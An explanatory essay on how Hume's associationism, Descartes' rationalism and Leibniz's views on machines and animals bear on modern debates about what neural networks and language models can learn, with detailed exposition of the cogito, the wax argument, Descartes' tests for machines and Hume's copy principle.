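# Hume, Descartes and Learning Machines: Association, Experience and the Rationalist Critique

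## Two pictures of the mind, and how a learning machine works

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) and the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) gave two accounts of the mind that people still draw on when they argue about what a machine can learn. Hume described a mind that gets its contents and habits from whatever experience it happens to have, while Descartes described one that starts from its own reason and reaches truths that experience could not supply. People now also apply this contrast to programs that learn from very large collections of examples, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Both admirers and critics have called such programs Humean, and the critics often use arguments that Descartes and his successors first made about machines and the limits of the senses.

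On Hume's account, the materials of every thought come from some perception. Someone who has smelled smoke can think of the smell later, and the thought is a fainter copy of the original. Thoughts also bring one another to mind. Smoke suggests fire because the two have come together before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* gives a longer example from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the century before Hume. Hobbes recalled a conversation about the civil war in which somebody suddenly asked the value of a Roman penny. He could reconstruct how each thought had led to the next without being a reason for it. The war had suggested the surrender of the king to his enemies, which suggested the betrayal of Christ, which suggested its price, thirty pence.

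A person who proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles connects thoughts in another way. Each step gives a reason for the next, and the conclusion covers triangles that nobody has drawn. Descartes took this kind of reasoning as the pattern for real knowledge. He found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking, and he held that reason could establish from there that God exists and that the mind is distinct from the body. He also denied that any machine could have such a mind. A machine might utter words, he wrote in 1637, but it could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey with that passage because language models appear to do what Descartes ruled out.

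### Four claims that people run together

Empiricism is the view that the materials of knowledge come from experience. Rationalism is the view that some knowledge comes from reason rather than experience. *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023) distinguishes rationalists in this sense from the self-described rationalists of websites such as LessWrong. Nativism is the claim that a mind starts with substantial built-in ideas, principles or special-purpose structure. Associationism is the claim that thoughts follow one another because past experience has linked them, not because one gives a reason for the next.

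Hume was an empiricist and an associationist, and Descartes was a rationalist and a nativist, but other philosophers have combined these views differently.

John Locke (1632–1704), the English philosopher who coined the phrase "association of ideas", was an empiricist but not much of an associationist. He traced all ideas to the senses or to the mind's observation of its own workings. Yet he thought that reason, when it works properly, follows real connections between ideas, and he described links formed by chance and custom as the root of madness.

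Locke also accepted knowledge by reason without accepting nativism. He attacked innate knowledge in the first book of his *Essay*, but he held that reason, working on ideas from experience, could establish mathematics, morality and the existence of God (*Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). He used reason as rationalists do, at least in arguing for God's existence.

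The Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown (1778–1820) was an associationist who reduced memory, imagination and judgment to sequences of associated feelings. He also held that people have "intuitive beliefs" that they do not learn from experience, such as the belief that one remains the same person over time.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends nativism without rationalism. He argued in 1992 that children of four or five already know too much about other people's minds to have learned it all. They know, for example, that injuries tend to cause pain and that pain makes it hard to concentrate. He concluded that much of this knowledge is innate and comes from natural selection, not from any act of rational insight by the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a looser definition, which counts anyone who accepts innate knowledge as a rationalist, including Carruthers. The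 narrower definition is more useful for discussing machines, since a programmer can build structure into a system without giving it a faculty of reason.

In present-day psychology and AI, empiricists and nativists now differ only in degree. Both accept that a mind needs some initial structure to learn anything, but they disagree about how specialised that structure must be. Buckner contrasts an inborn fly detector, which only triggers a dart of the tongue, with an inborn memory that can store any experience. The memory is domain-general, meaning usable for any subject matter, while the fly detector is extremely domain-specific. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* applies the distinction to machines, where a nativist system starts with features specific to some subject and an empiricist system starts only with general ones.

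### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer of units before it, multiplies each number by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes a new number on. A large network has billions of weights. Programmers decide how the units connect and how they pass numbers along, but they write no rules about cats or verbs. What the network can do with either depends mostly on its weights, which come from training.

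Suppose a network has to learn to tell pictures of cats from other pictures. At the start, its weights hold almost no information about the task and its answers are useless. The training procedure feeds in a picture, compares the network's answer with the correct label, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more pictures, millions of times. The goal is a set of weights that also gives the right answer for pictures that were not in the training set. This is a form of error correction, and computer scientists call it supervised learning because each example comes with its correct answer.

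Language models are trained by a form of supervised learning in which nobody has to write the answers, because any stretch of text already shows what comes next. Given the words "To be or not to", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights so that the actual next token, "be", becomes more probable. Developers repeat this over collections that often run to trillions of words, without labelling the nouns or explaining the grammar. To write, the trained model chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

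Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which the processing of each word can depend on the words around it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model can draw on "class" when it processes "it". Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it further on sample requests paired with good replies.

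Reinforcement learning adds a way to learn from consequences when nobody supplies the right answer. A chess program may receive only the result at the end of a game, with no information about which moves helped. One solution is to train a network to predict, from any position, how well the game will go, using its later predictions to correct its earlier ones. The program can then prefer moves that lead to promising positions. With language models, the reward can come from people who rank the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

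A description of training cannot settle by itself what a trained model can do. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while someone chats with it. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026) argues from this that an associative training process can produce a system whose step-by-step work on a hard problem is not associative at all. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The inference leaves out later rounds of training and treats the training target as a full account of what the model does.

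### What brings Hume to mind

A newly created network has almost no content, just as Hume's mind has no ideas before its first perceptions. Training changes the network in small steps, and repetition strengthens what it learns. If "pepper" often follows "salt and" in the training text, the model comes to assign "pepper" a high probability after those words, much as Hume thought that people come to expect whatever has usually followed. What the network learns therefore depends on its training data.

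AI researchers have themselves connected Hume to machine learning. The family tree in *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) begins with Aristotle's remarks on memory and runs through Hume's laws of association to modern neural networks. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) draws a more exact link. It compares the usual assumption in supervised learning, that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, to Hume's point that inference from experience presupposes a uniform nature. It also describes certain systems that predict the next step of a sequence as embodying "Humean empiricism".

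The same paper points out that many different generalisations fit any finite set of data, so every learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer some of them over others. In a network, part of that bias comes from the design. Networks for vision, for example, often process every small patch of an image in the same way, which builds in the assumption that an edge is an edge wherever it appears. The transformer has its own built-in preferences. It is therefore fair to say that these networks have little built-in content, but false to say that nothing is built in.

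### The charges in the name of reason

Critics have brought six charges against learning machines of this kind, and several are older than the machines.

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a sentence can be grammatical without being likely. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but any English speaker can tell that it is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. Chomsky thought a statistical model could classify both strings as equally remote from English. He later argued that children hear too little speech to work out their grammar from it, so part of that grammar must be innate.

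Association can explain why the idea of flying follows the idea of birds, but critics say it cannot explain how the two combine into the thought that birds fly, which can be true or false. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a pattern called systematicity. They argued that a network either fails to guarantee this pattern or guarantees it only by imitating an old-fashioned rule-based computer.

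In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) criticizes a program that its makers at Google DeepMind had presented as learning board games from a blank slate. He holds that much of what is innate in animals consists of mechanisms for learning, and that AI mainly needs more of these mechanisms rather than ready-made facts.

A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl criticizes a "radical empiricism" in machine learning that expects all knowledge to come from patterns in data. He argues that a learner cannot work out from such patterns alone what would happen if someone intervened.

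The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because nothing in its training connects the words to things. Hume's theory suggests a similar objection: if every simple idea copies an earlier impression, a system that has never sensed anything would seem to have no ideas. In *AI Subjectivity Without Embodiment* (2026), Wu and Hu use Hume's empiricism to argue that AI is not a subject at all. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) more cautiously compares learning from text to what Hume called education, the repetition of ideas to someone who has not witnessed the events. But Hume's pupils could already have gathered the basic materials of those ideas through their own senses, so the comparison leaves open whether a language model has any such materials.

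The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who defended innate principles against Locke, argued that experience cannot establish necessary truths, such as those of mathematics. He wrote that "the senses never give anything but instances", and no number of agreeing instances shows that something must be so. If he is right, a machine that learns only from examples would never arrive at a proof.

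### "Humean" and "Cartesian" as labels

These charges mostly target a mind that starts blank and has a single mechanism, association. Hume probably did not believe in such a mind. *Hume's Externalist Gambit* notes that the principles of association must be part of the mind's original make-up, and Hume also relied on a faculty of imagination. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this cheating, because they thought an associationist had no right to such a faculty. Buckner answers that Hume's copy principle covers only the origin of simple ideas and does not require the faculties that work on those ideas to come from experience. Hume also did not think that all knowledge rests on repeated observation. He held that thought alone can discover the truths of geometry and arithmetic, though he took them to concern relations among our ideas.

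"Cartesian" fits the modern critics just as loosely. Descartes thought sense experience was crucial to the study of nature. Chomsky described his view of language as rationalist, but he takes the innate part to be capacities that shape how language develops. Locke also thought that people are born with capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the opposition between rationalists and empiricists is best avoided outside debates about innate knowledge.

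The blank mind that the critics describe is closer to behaviourism, the twentieth-century school of psychology that tried to explain conduct by conditioning. But even the behaviourists don't match it exactly. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, an empiricist who had no objection to innate dispositions, remarked that they were "cheerfully up to [their] neck in innate mechanisms", since an animal without drives, reflexes and a sense of which things are alike could not be conditioned.

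## 1637 to 1714: Descartes and Leibniz on reason, machines and animals

Descartes found most of what his teachers had taught him far less certain than a proof in geometry. He says in *A Discourse on Method* (1637) that he left one of the most celebrated schools in Europe full of doubts, then travelled and found other nations happily following customs that seemed ridiculous at home. He decided not to believe too firmly in anything he had learned only from example and custom. Hume would later argue that nearly all our expectations about the world come from custom, but Descartes saw it mostly as a source of errors to clear away.

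### Doubt and the thinking self

Descartes set aside any belief that he could find the slightest reason to doubt, even if he could not show it was false. He questioned the sources of his beliefs, because checking each belief would have been an endless task. He gave the fullest version of this method in his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), where the doubt grows in stages.

Descartes does not completely trust the senses, because they sometimes mislead people about things that are tiny or far away. It still seems beyond doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a sheet of paper. But he has dreamed such scenes while lying undressed in bed, and he can find no certain mark that separates waking from sleep. Some things seem certain even in a dream. Just as a painter who invents a siren still uses real colours, a dreamer still works with shape, size and number, and two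 and three make five whether he is asleep or awake. He needs a stronger reason to doubt arithmetic, so he considers that an all-powerful God might have made him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Since people call God supremely good, he ends by imagining instead a malicious demon who uses unlimited power and cunning to deceive him.

Descartes cannot be wrong that he exists, because the demon could not deceive him if he did not exist. Doubting is a kind of thinking, so any attempt to doubt that he exists proves that he does. In the *Discourse* he writes "I think, therefore I am", and the argument is called the cogito after the Latin version of that phrase. In the *Meditations* he says that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it. This certainty holds only while he is thinking, and it does not settle whether he has a body.

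Descartes then asks what this "I" is and rejects whatever the demon could be faking. He rules out eating and walking because they need a body. Thinking remains, so he concludes that he is a thinking thing, one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and senses. He includes sensing because, even if there is no fire, he seems to feel heat, and he cannot be wrong that it seems so. Hume later answered that when he looked into himself he found particular perceptions and never a self that had them.

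In the *Discourse* Descartes argued that because he could suppose he had no body but could not suppose he did not exist, he was a substance that needs no body. This does not follow, because someone who has never studied chemistry can doubt that a glass contains hydrogen without doubting that it contains water, even though water contains hydrogen. Descartes was more careful in the *Meditations*, where he at first admits that the body he doubts might be the same thing as the self he is sure of, and leaves the proof that they differ until the sixth and last meditation.

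### The wax, and where ideas come from

It still seems to Descartes that he knows the things he can see and touch better than a self he cannot picture. So he takes a piece of wax fresh from the hive. It is hard and cold, tastes a little of honey, smells of flowers and makes a sound when he raps it. When he holds it near the fire, it loses its taste and smell, changes colour and shape, and becomes a hot liquid that makes no sound. Nobody doubts that it is the same wax, yet everything his senses told him about it has changed. What he understood by "the wax" must have been a body that takes up space and can change its shape. He did not get that from his imagination either, because the wax could take on more shapes than he could run through in his mind. He concludes that he grasps what the wax is by an act of judgment.

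He says the same of the people he sees from his window. Strictly, he sees only hats and coats, which could cover automatons, and he judges that there are people under them.

An empiricist can accept much of this. The example makes a good case that judging goes beyond what we sense at that moment, but it does not show where the notions used in the judgment came from. Someone could have formed the notion of a lasting body by watching many things melt.

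Descartes tentatively sorts his ideas by origin. Some seem to come from outside him, such as those of a noise, the sun or the heat of a fire. He has made up others, such as sirens and hippogriffs. Others seem to be innate, because he appears to draw his understanding of what a thing is, what truth is and what thinking is from his own nature alone. He says that he has not yet found out where his ideas really come from. But when his eyes give him an idea of a small sun, and astronomical reasoning, which he thinks may draw on innate notions, gives him an idea of a sun many times larger than the earth, he believes the reasoning. He also rejects the maxim, common in the universities of his day, that nothing is in the understanding that was not first in the senses, because he holds that the ideas of God and of the soul were never in the senses.

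### From one certainty to others

When Descartes asks what makes him so sure of the cogito, he finds only that he sees very clearly that one must exist in order to think. He concludes, as a general rule, that whatever he conceives very clearly and distinctly is true. The rule would let him trust arithmetic and geometry again. But a deceiving God could make him go wrong even there, so he has to show that God exists and is not a deceiver.

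Descartes's main proof of God's existence starts from his own doubt. It is more perfect to know than to doubt, so he is imperfect, yet he has the idea of a perfect being. He holds that an idea needs a cause equal to what it represents. If a craftsman has an idea for a marvellous machine, the design must come from his own skill or someone else's. An imperfect being could not be the source of the idea of perfection, so a perfect being must have put it in him. His second proof is that existence belongs to the idea of a perfect being, just as having angles that add up to two right angles belongs to the idea of a triangle. He concludes that our clear and distinct ideas must be true, because everything real in us comes from God and a perfect being would not deceive.

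Much of Descartes's argument depends on the principle about causes. Anyone who thinks people can form the idea of perfection by mentally removing the limits on their own knowledge and power has no reason to accept the argument past that point.

The best-known objection, though, is that Descartes argues in a circle. He uses clear and distinct ideas to prove that God exists, and he uses God to show that clear and distinct ideas are true. He comes close to saying so himself in the *Discourse*, where he writes that this rule "is certain only because God is or exists". The theologian Antoine Arnauld raised the problem in 1641 in his objections to the *Meditations*, which Descartes printed with the book along with his replies.

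Descartes replied that he does not need God to guarantee what he is clearly perceiving now. While people attend to two and three making five, they cannot help believing it. They need the guarantee later, when they remember having proved something but no longer have the reasons in mind. So a person can first follow the proof of God's existence with every step in mind, and then rely on remembered results.

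This reply removes the simplest version of the circle, but it less clearly answers Descartes's own doubt that God could make him go wrong even about what he sees as clearly as possible. Something is not true just because he can't help believing it while he attends to it. The reply also depends on memory, which had long worried him. Sutton notes in *Memory* that in the early *Rules* Descartes advised going over a chain of reasoning repeatedly, until one could take it in so fast that one hardly needed memory.

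### Association belongs to the body

Descartes thought ordinary memory was a process in the brain. He set out a detailed theory of it in the *Treatise on Man* (also translated as the *Treatise on the Human Being*), which he wrote in the early 1630s and held back after the Church condemned Galileo. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that God has made as much like a human body as possible. Its nerves are pipes that carry "animal spirits", a very fine and lively part of the blood. He compares the machine to the water-driven figures in the royal gardens. A visitor who approaches a bathing Diana steps on flagstones that make her hide among the reeds, and if he follows her, Neptune comes out and threatens him with a trident. Once God joins a soul to the body, the soul sits in the brain like the engineer at the controls of the fountains and can start, stop or redirect the flow, but the machine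 also runs without a soul.

Descartes held that as the animal spirits pass through the brain, they widen the pores between its fibres, and a pore they have opened before opens more easily the next time. Emanuela Scribano explains the theory in Antoine-Mahut and Gaukroger's *Descartes' Treatise on Man and its Reception* (2016). Descartes compared the brain to a cloth that someone has pierced with small metal points. The holes close, but the cloth gives way most easily in the same places. Pores that have opened together several times also tend to reopen together, so opening some opens the rest. He used this to explain why someone who sees two eyes and a nose immediately imagines a forehead and a mouth, and why the sight of fire brings heat to mind. Hume's association of ideas, about a century later, works in much the same way.

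Sutton explains that, on this theory, remembering means recreating a pattern of motion, and many traces share the same part of the brain. Descartes thought that a single fold could serve for all things that resemble one another. The English writer Joseph Glanvill complained in 1661 that so many conflicting motions would leave only disorder in our heads. Similarly, a neural network keeps what it has learned from many examples in one set of weights, and Sutton's 1998 history of memory traces runs from Descartes to connectionism, the study of the mind using such networks.

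Descartes saw that training animals depends on this kind of memory. He wrote in 1630 that a dog whipped five or six times while a violin played would howl and run when it heard the music again. A magpie that gets a titbit whenever it says "good day" to its mistress will keep saying it, without any thought of greeting her. His best example is the setter, in article 50 of *Passions of the soul* (1649). A dog naturally runs towards a partridge and away from a gunshot, but hunters train setters to stop when they see the partridge and run towards it when they hear the shot.

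Descartes used the setter to encourage his readers. If trainers can change the brain of an animal without reason, people should be able to do even better with their own fears and desires. People already have many learned associations. By nature a spoken word makes us think only of its sound, and habit leads us to think of its meaning. A single event can be enough to form an association. Someone who comes across something disgusting in a favourite dish may never be able to look at that dish again without revulsion.

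Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology* (2007), argues that this amounts to a psychology without a mind, one that goes well beyond reflexes to cover everything animals do and much of what people do. On Hatfield's reading, one person runs from a bear and another stands and fights because past experience has left their brains in different states. Descartes therefore thought that bodies could learn from experience without a soul.

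It is harder to say whether Descartes thought animals feel anything. Hatfield thinks he did not, and most of Descartes's followers read him that way. Other scholars think he denied animals an immaterial mind and self-awareness, but not sensation. In article 50 he says that animals lack reason and "perhaps" thought. Scribano shows from his letters that he came to think a brain trace becomes a recollection only when the mind recognises it as like an earlier one. The dog that runs from the violin is reacting to a trace, and on this view it does not know that it is remembering.

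### Two tests for telling a machine from a person

If a body can do so much by itself, how could anyone tell a person from a well-made machine? Descartes answers in Part V of the *Discourse*. He thinks we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but we could recognize a machine that looked and behaved like a human being by its speech and by the range of things it could do.

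Descartes could easily imagine a machine that utters words, even in response to what someone does to it. It might ask what you want if you touched it in one place, and cry out that it hurts if you touched it in another. But he thought it could not vary its words to suit whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can.

The test of action works in a similar way. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Excelling at one task is not proof of reason, since a clock keeps time more exactly than we can. Animals also outdo us at some tasks and show no skill at others, and Descartes argued that if their successes came from reason, they would beat us at everything.

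Descartes rested both tests on the argument that reason is a "universal instrument", which people can use on any occasion, while an organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. A machine may cry out when touched in one spot because a mechanism connects that spot to its voice, but its builder would have to add another mechanism for every other situation. Descartes calls it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough organs for all the situations of life. In the language of his time, this meant impossible for all practical purposes, not logically contradictory.

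Descartes also applied the tests to animals, and argued that they don't fail merely because they lack the right organs. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they can't speak in a way that shows they understand what they are saying. People born deaf and mute can't use the organs of speech, yet they invent signs. Since it takes very little reason to talk, he concluded that animals have none.

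The premise most open to attack is that every action needs its own arrangement of parts. Descartes' theory of memory lets a machine acquire new responses after it is built, and lets one fold take the place of many. In the *Treatise* he even says that memory could lead a machine without a soul to imitate all the movements of real people. Hatfield takes this for an exaggeration, because Descartes ruled it out a few years later in the *Discourse*. But Descartes does not explain there why further training could not eventually produce a machine that holds a conversation. Language models now answer sensibly on almost any subject, and machines can do more and more kinds of work, though people still argue about what this proves about reason.

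A machine that passed both tests would refute Descartes's prediction about machines, but it would not by itself refute his view that the soul is immaterial, which he derived from the cogito and the rule about clear and distinct ideas.

### Leibniz: expecting without knowing why

Leibniz agreed that reason separates people from animals, but he thought Descartes was wrong about animals. He believed they have souls, perception and memory. He also denied that any machine could perceive. In section 17 of *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* reconstructs his reasoning. A perception brings many things together in a single subject, but matter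 always divides into further parts, so no piece of matter can be that subject. On this view, mechanism alone cannot explain even a dog's fear of a stick.

Yet Leibniz was more willing than Descartes to treat reasoning as following rules. He approved of Hobbes's remark that everything the mind does is computation, and he planned an artificial language in which people could settle their disputes by calculating. The two therefore disagreed about which part of the mind no machine could have, with Descartes thinking it was reason and Leibniz perception.

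Leibniz thought that animals had no grasp of why things happen. A dog shown a stick that has hurt it remembers the pain, howls and runs away. In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke from about 1704, he calls such sequences "only a shadow of reasoning". The animal goes from one image to another, and expects things to go together in the world because their images go together in its memory.

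People do this too. Leibniz compares them to the "empirics", physicians who had a practice but no theory, and says that we are all empirics in three quarters of what we do. In section 28 of the *Monadology*, he writes that anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has acts like an empiric, and that only the astronomer expects it on the basis of reason.

The empiric makes mistakes when circumstances change. In *Reflections on the Souls of Beasts*, a short piece that its first editor dated to 1710, Leibniz imagines a Dutchman who goes into an inn in a Turkish city to look for beer. He has always found beer in inns, but the connection is accidental. Leibniz makes the same point about people who have learned arithmetic by rote. They know the rules but not the reasons for them, and cannot answer unusual questions.

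Knowing the cause of a regularity helps a person see where it will break down. The Greeks and Romans found that night followed day within every twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think that this holds near the North Pole. Leibniz thinks that the sun may one day cease to exist, so even the astronomer's knowledge of the sunrise is not knowledge of a necessary truth. The truths of mathematics are necessary, since their opposite is impossible. Later in the *New Essays*, Leibniz proves that two and two are four by defining 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1. Then 2 + 2 is 2 + 1 + 1, which is 3 + 1, which is 4. Counting a thousand pairs of pairs would give excellent evidence for the same result, but would not show why the next count has to agree.

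Leibniz held that without the senses we would never think of mathematical truths, and that experiments can confirm a result as a check confirms a long sum. But the proof has to come from principles in the mind, which he called innate, though he did not mean that babies think about them. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to bring the figure out, but the block is more inclined to that shape than to others. Leibniz suspected that Locke did not really disagree, since Locke admitted that some ideas come from the mind's reflection on itself. If innate ideas are only dispositions, he and Locke differ only in degree, as nativists and empiricists do today.

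Leibniz moves rather quickly from how people prove necessary truths to where the principles of proof come from. Instances cannot establish necessity, but a mind that learned only from instances might still learn to construct a proof, because the rules of proof might be among the things it learned. His rote learner of arithmetic picks up rules and goes no further, but he gives no argument that everyone who starts that way must stop there.

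Leibniz also allows that reason supports the expectation that the future will usually resemble the past, though this expectation can be wrong. He does not explain how reason could support it, and Hume would argue that it cannot.

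## 1739: Hume's impressions, ideas and three relations of association

Hume published the first two volumes of *A Treatise of Human Nature* anonymously in January 1739, when he was twenty-seven. He wanted to see how much of human thinking he could explain by the linking of images, which Leibniz had called only a shadow of reasoning. He meant to limit his conclusions about the mind to those that experience supported. Readers complained that the book was obscure. In 1740 he published a short pamphlet, *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, in which he explains the book's main argument and writes about "our author" as if he were someone else.

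### Impressions and ideas

Hume uses "perception" for anything present to the mind, and he divides perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first occur. Ideas are fainter versions of them, used in thinking and remembering. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of the *Treatise*, he takes reading the book as an example. The look and feel of the page are impressions, as is any immediate pleasure or annoyance the book causes, while everything else it brings to mind is an idea. Locke had used "idea" for all of these, and Hume thought this had confused the debate about innate ideas.

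Hume says the only difference between impressions and ideas is their force and liveliness. The pain of a burn is much stronger than the memory of it, but the memory contains nothing that was not in the pain. He allows that fever or madness can make ideas almost as vivid as sensations, and that some impressions are too faint to tell from ideas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, some scholars take liveliness to be the way a perception feels, and others take it to be the way a perception behaves in the mind.

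Impressions and ideas can both be simple or complex. An apple gives a complex impression because we can tell its colour, taste and smell apart, while a single shade of red is simple because it has no parts to distinguish. Ideas can also produce new impressions. Someone who remembers a pain may begin to fear it, and this fear is an impression that the mind can then copy as an idea. For Hume, experience therefore includes what people feel as well as what they see and hear.

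### The copy principle

Hume held that complex ideas need not copy complex impressions. He could imagine the New Jerusalem, the heavenly city of the Bible, with a pavement of gold and walls of rubies, though he had never seen it. He had seen Paris, but he could not form an idea that reproduced all its streets and houses. He found no such mismatch among simple perceptions. His copy principle is that every simple idea, when it first appears, derives from a simple impression that it exactly represents.

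Going through his own perceptions, Hume finds that every simple idea has a simple impression like it, and every simple impression has a matching idea. He cannot check them all, so he challenges anyone who doubts this to produce one without its partner. He thinks so many matching pairs cannot be an accident, so one side must depend on the other. He also finds that the impression always comes first. To give a child the idea of scarlet, for example, people show the child something scarlet. They don't try to produce the sensation by getting the child to think of it. He concludes that impressions cause ideas.

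In *Hume and the Mechanics of Mind*, Owen argues that Hume does not assume from the start that ideas depend on impressions. Hume introduces ideas as "faint images" of impressions, and an image depends on its original, but Owen reads this description as deliberately loose. The argument itself relies only on the resemblance between ideas and impressions, which does not show which is the copy.

Hume says that someone blind or deaf from birth has no trace of the ideas that belong to the missing sense. The same is true of someone whose senses work but who has never experienced the right object, since nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without tasting one. His *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which retells much of the theory, adds that a blind man who gained his sight would have no difficulty in conceiving colours. The same rule applies to feelings to a lesser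 degree. A man of mild manners, for example, can form no idea of relentless revenge.

These cases are strong evidence against the view that people could have ideas of colour without ever seeing. They are weaker evidence against Leibniz, who also thought the senses necessary, but as a means of bringing out what is already in the mind. The fact that an experience comes before an idea does not show whether it supplied the idea or only prompted it. With colours, the exact likeness between idea and impression makes copying the simpler explanation. Other ideas, such as those of God or of a material substance, do not obviously resemble any sensation.

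Hume asks which impression the idea of substance comes from. Nobody thinks substance is a colour, a sound or a taste, and it is not a passion either. He concludes that our idea of gold is only a collection of qualities, such as yellowness, weight and the capacity to melt, which the imagination unites under one name. When people discover that gold dissolves in *aqua regia*, a mixture of acids, they add that to the collection. Descartes had claimed to grasp a body behind the qualities of the wax, but Hume thinks there is nothing further to grasp. He also thinks people can form the idea of God by increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom they find in their own minds.

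In the *Abstract*, Hume says that when he can find no impression behind a philosopher's term, he concludes that the term means nothing. In the *Enquiry*, he says more cautiously that failing to find one will help to confirm a suspicion that the term has no meaning. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because Hume generalises the copy principle from cases and admits an exception to it.

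### The missing shade of blue

Hume imagines a man who has had his sight for thirty years and knows every colour except one shade of blue. If someone sets out all the other blues in order, from the deepest to the lightest, the man will notice a gap, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbours do. Hume thinks most people will agree that the man could form the idea of the missing shade from his own imagination. That would be a simple idea without its own impression. Hume replies that the case is so unusual that it is hardly worth noticing, and he leaves the principle as it was.

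The exception is hard to limit to blue, because a man who can fill a gap in the blues can presumably fill one in the greens or in a scale of notes. Hume himself mentions sounds when he introduces the example. The man cannot build the missing shade from other ideas, because a simple idea has no parts, so he must have some ability besides copying impressions and combining ideas.

Hume provides some of what he needs to explain the missing shade in *Of abstract ideas*, a later section of the *Treatise*. In a note there he says that simple ideas can resemble one another without sharing any part. Blue is more like green than like scarlet, though all three are simple. A person can therefore put shades in order and tell from a missing shade's neighbours where it belongs. Hume also explains how people distinguish things they cannot separate. Nobody can separate the colour of a white marble globe from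 its shape, but someone who has also seen a black globe and a white cube can attend to its likeness to the first in shape or to the second in colour. Williams, in *Is Hume's shade of blue a red herring?*, thinks that this account suggests a systematic way of handling simple ideas that copy no impression, and asks why Hume never went back and applied it to the missing shade.

On this reading the man still depends on having seen other blues, and someone blind from birth could not fill the gap. The example therefore refutes the rule that every simple idea has its own impression, but not the looser claim that all ideas of colour depend on seeing colours. It also somewhat weakens Hume's test for empty words, because a word might stand for an idea that closely resembles others but has no impression of its own. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, considers the suggestion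 that Hume was secretly letting innate truths of reason back in, but objects that the whole argument of the *Treatise* after that point would then have had to be different.

### Memory and imagination

An impression can return as an idea in either memory or imagination. Ideas in memory are livelier, and they keep the order and position of the original impressions. A careful historian who relates a later event before an earlier one for convenience will point this out, and so put the event back in its place. Someone who remembers a melody has to think of the notes in the order he heard them.

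The imagination can take ideas apart and put them together in any order, which is how it produces winged horses and fiery dragons. A person thinks of a golden mountain by joining the ideas of gold and a mountain, and of a virtuous horse by joining the animal's shape to the virtue he knows from his own feelings. The mind can also enlarge or reduce its materials, but Hume holds that it cannot make new ones.

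The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes two senses of "imagination" in Hume. The narrow sense covers whims and prejudices, and the broad sense covers every kind of thinking except memory, including reasoning. Unlike Descartes, Hume posits no separate faculty of pure intellect for ideas that are nothing like sensations.

### Three relations

Hume thinks something must guide the imagination, because it can join any ideas at all, yet people regularly join the same ones. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, a section of the *Enquiry*, he points out that even in the loosest conversation, a person who changes the subject can usually name the thoughts that led to the new one. He also says that languages with no contact between them have words for nearly the same complex ideas. The point about languages is weak evidence, since people everywhere have similar bodies and needs, which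 alone could give them similar words.

Hume finds three relations that lead from one idea to another: resemblance, contiguity (nearness in space or time), and cause and effect. A picture makes us think of what it depicts. When somebody mentions one room in a building, the talk naturally turns to the others. The thought of a wound makes us think of the pain that follows.

In the *Treatise*, Hume adds that resemblance alone is enough to lead the mind from one idea to another. Contiguity works through habit, which the imagination acquires gradually as the senses pass over neighbouring things in order. Cause and effect makes the strongest link, which he later explains by custom, the habit that repetition forms. Two things can also be linked through others between them, but the link weakens with each step, so a fourth cousin comes to mind less readily than a brother.

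Hume wrote that he knew of no philosopher who had tried to list the principles of association. In notes on *Of the connexion or association of ideas*, G. J. Mattey similarly contrasts Hume with Locke, who described the kinds of complex ideas at length but gave no general principles for how the mind produces them. In early editions of the *Enquiry*, Hume also applied the three relations to literature, writing that Ovid connected the parts of his poems by resemblance, and that historians connect the events they describe by contiguity and by cause and effect.

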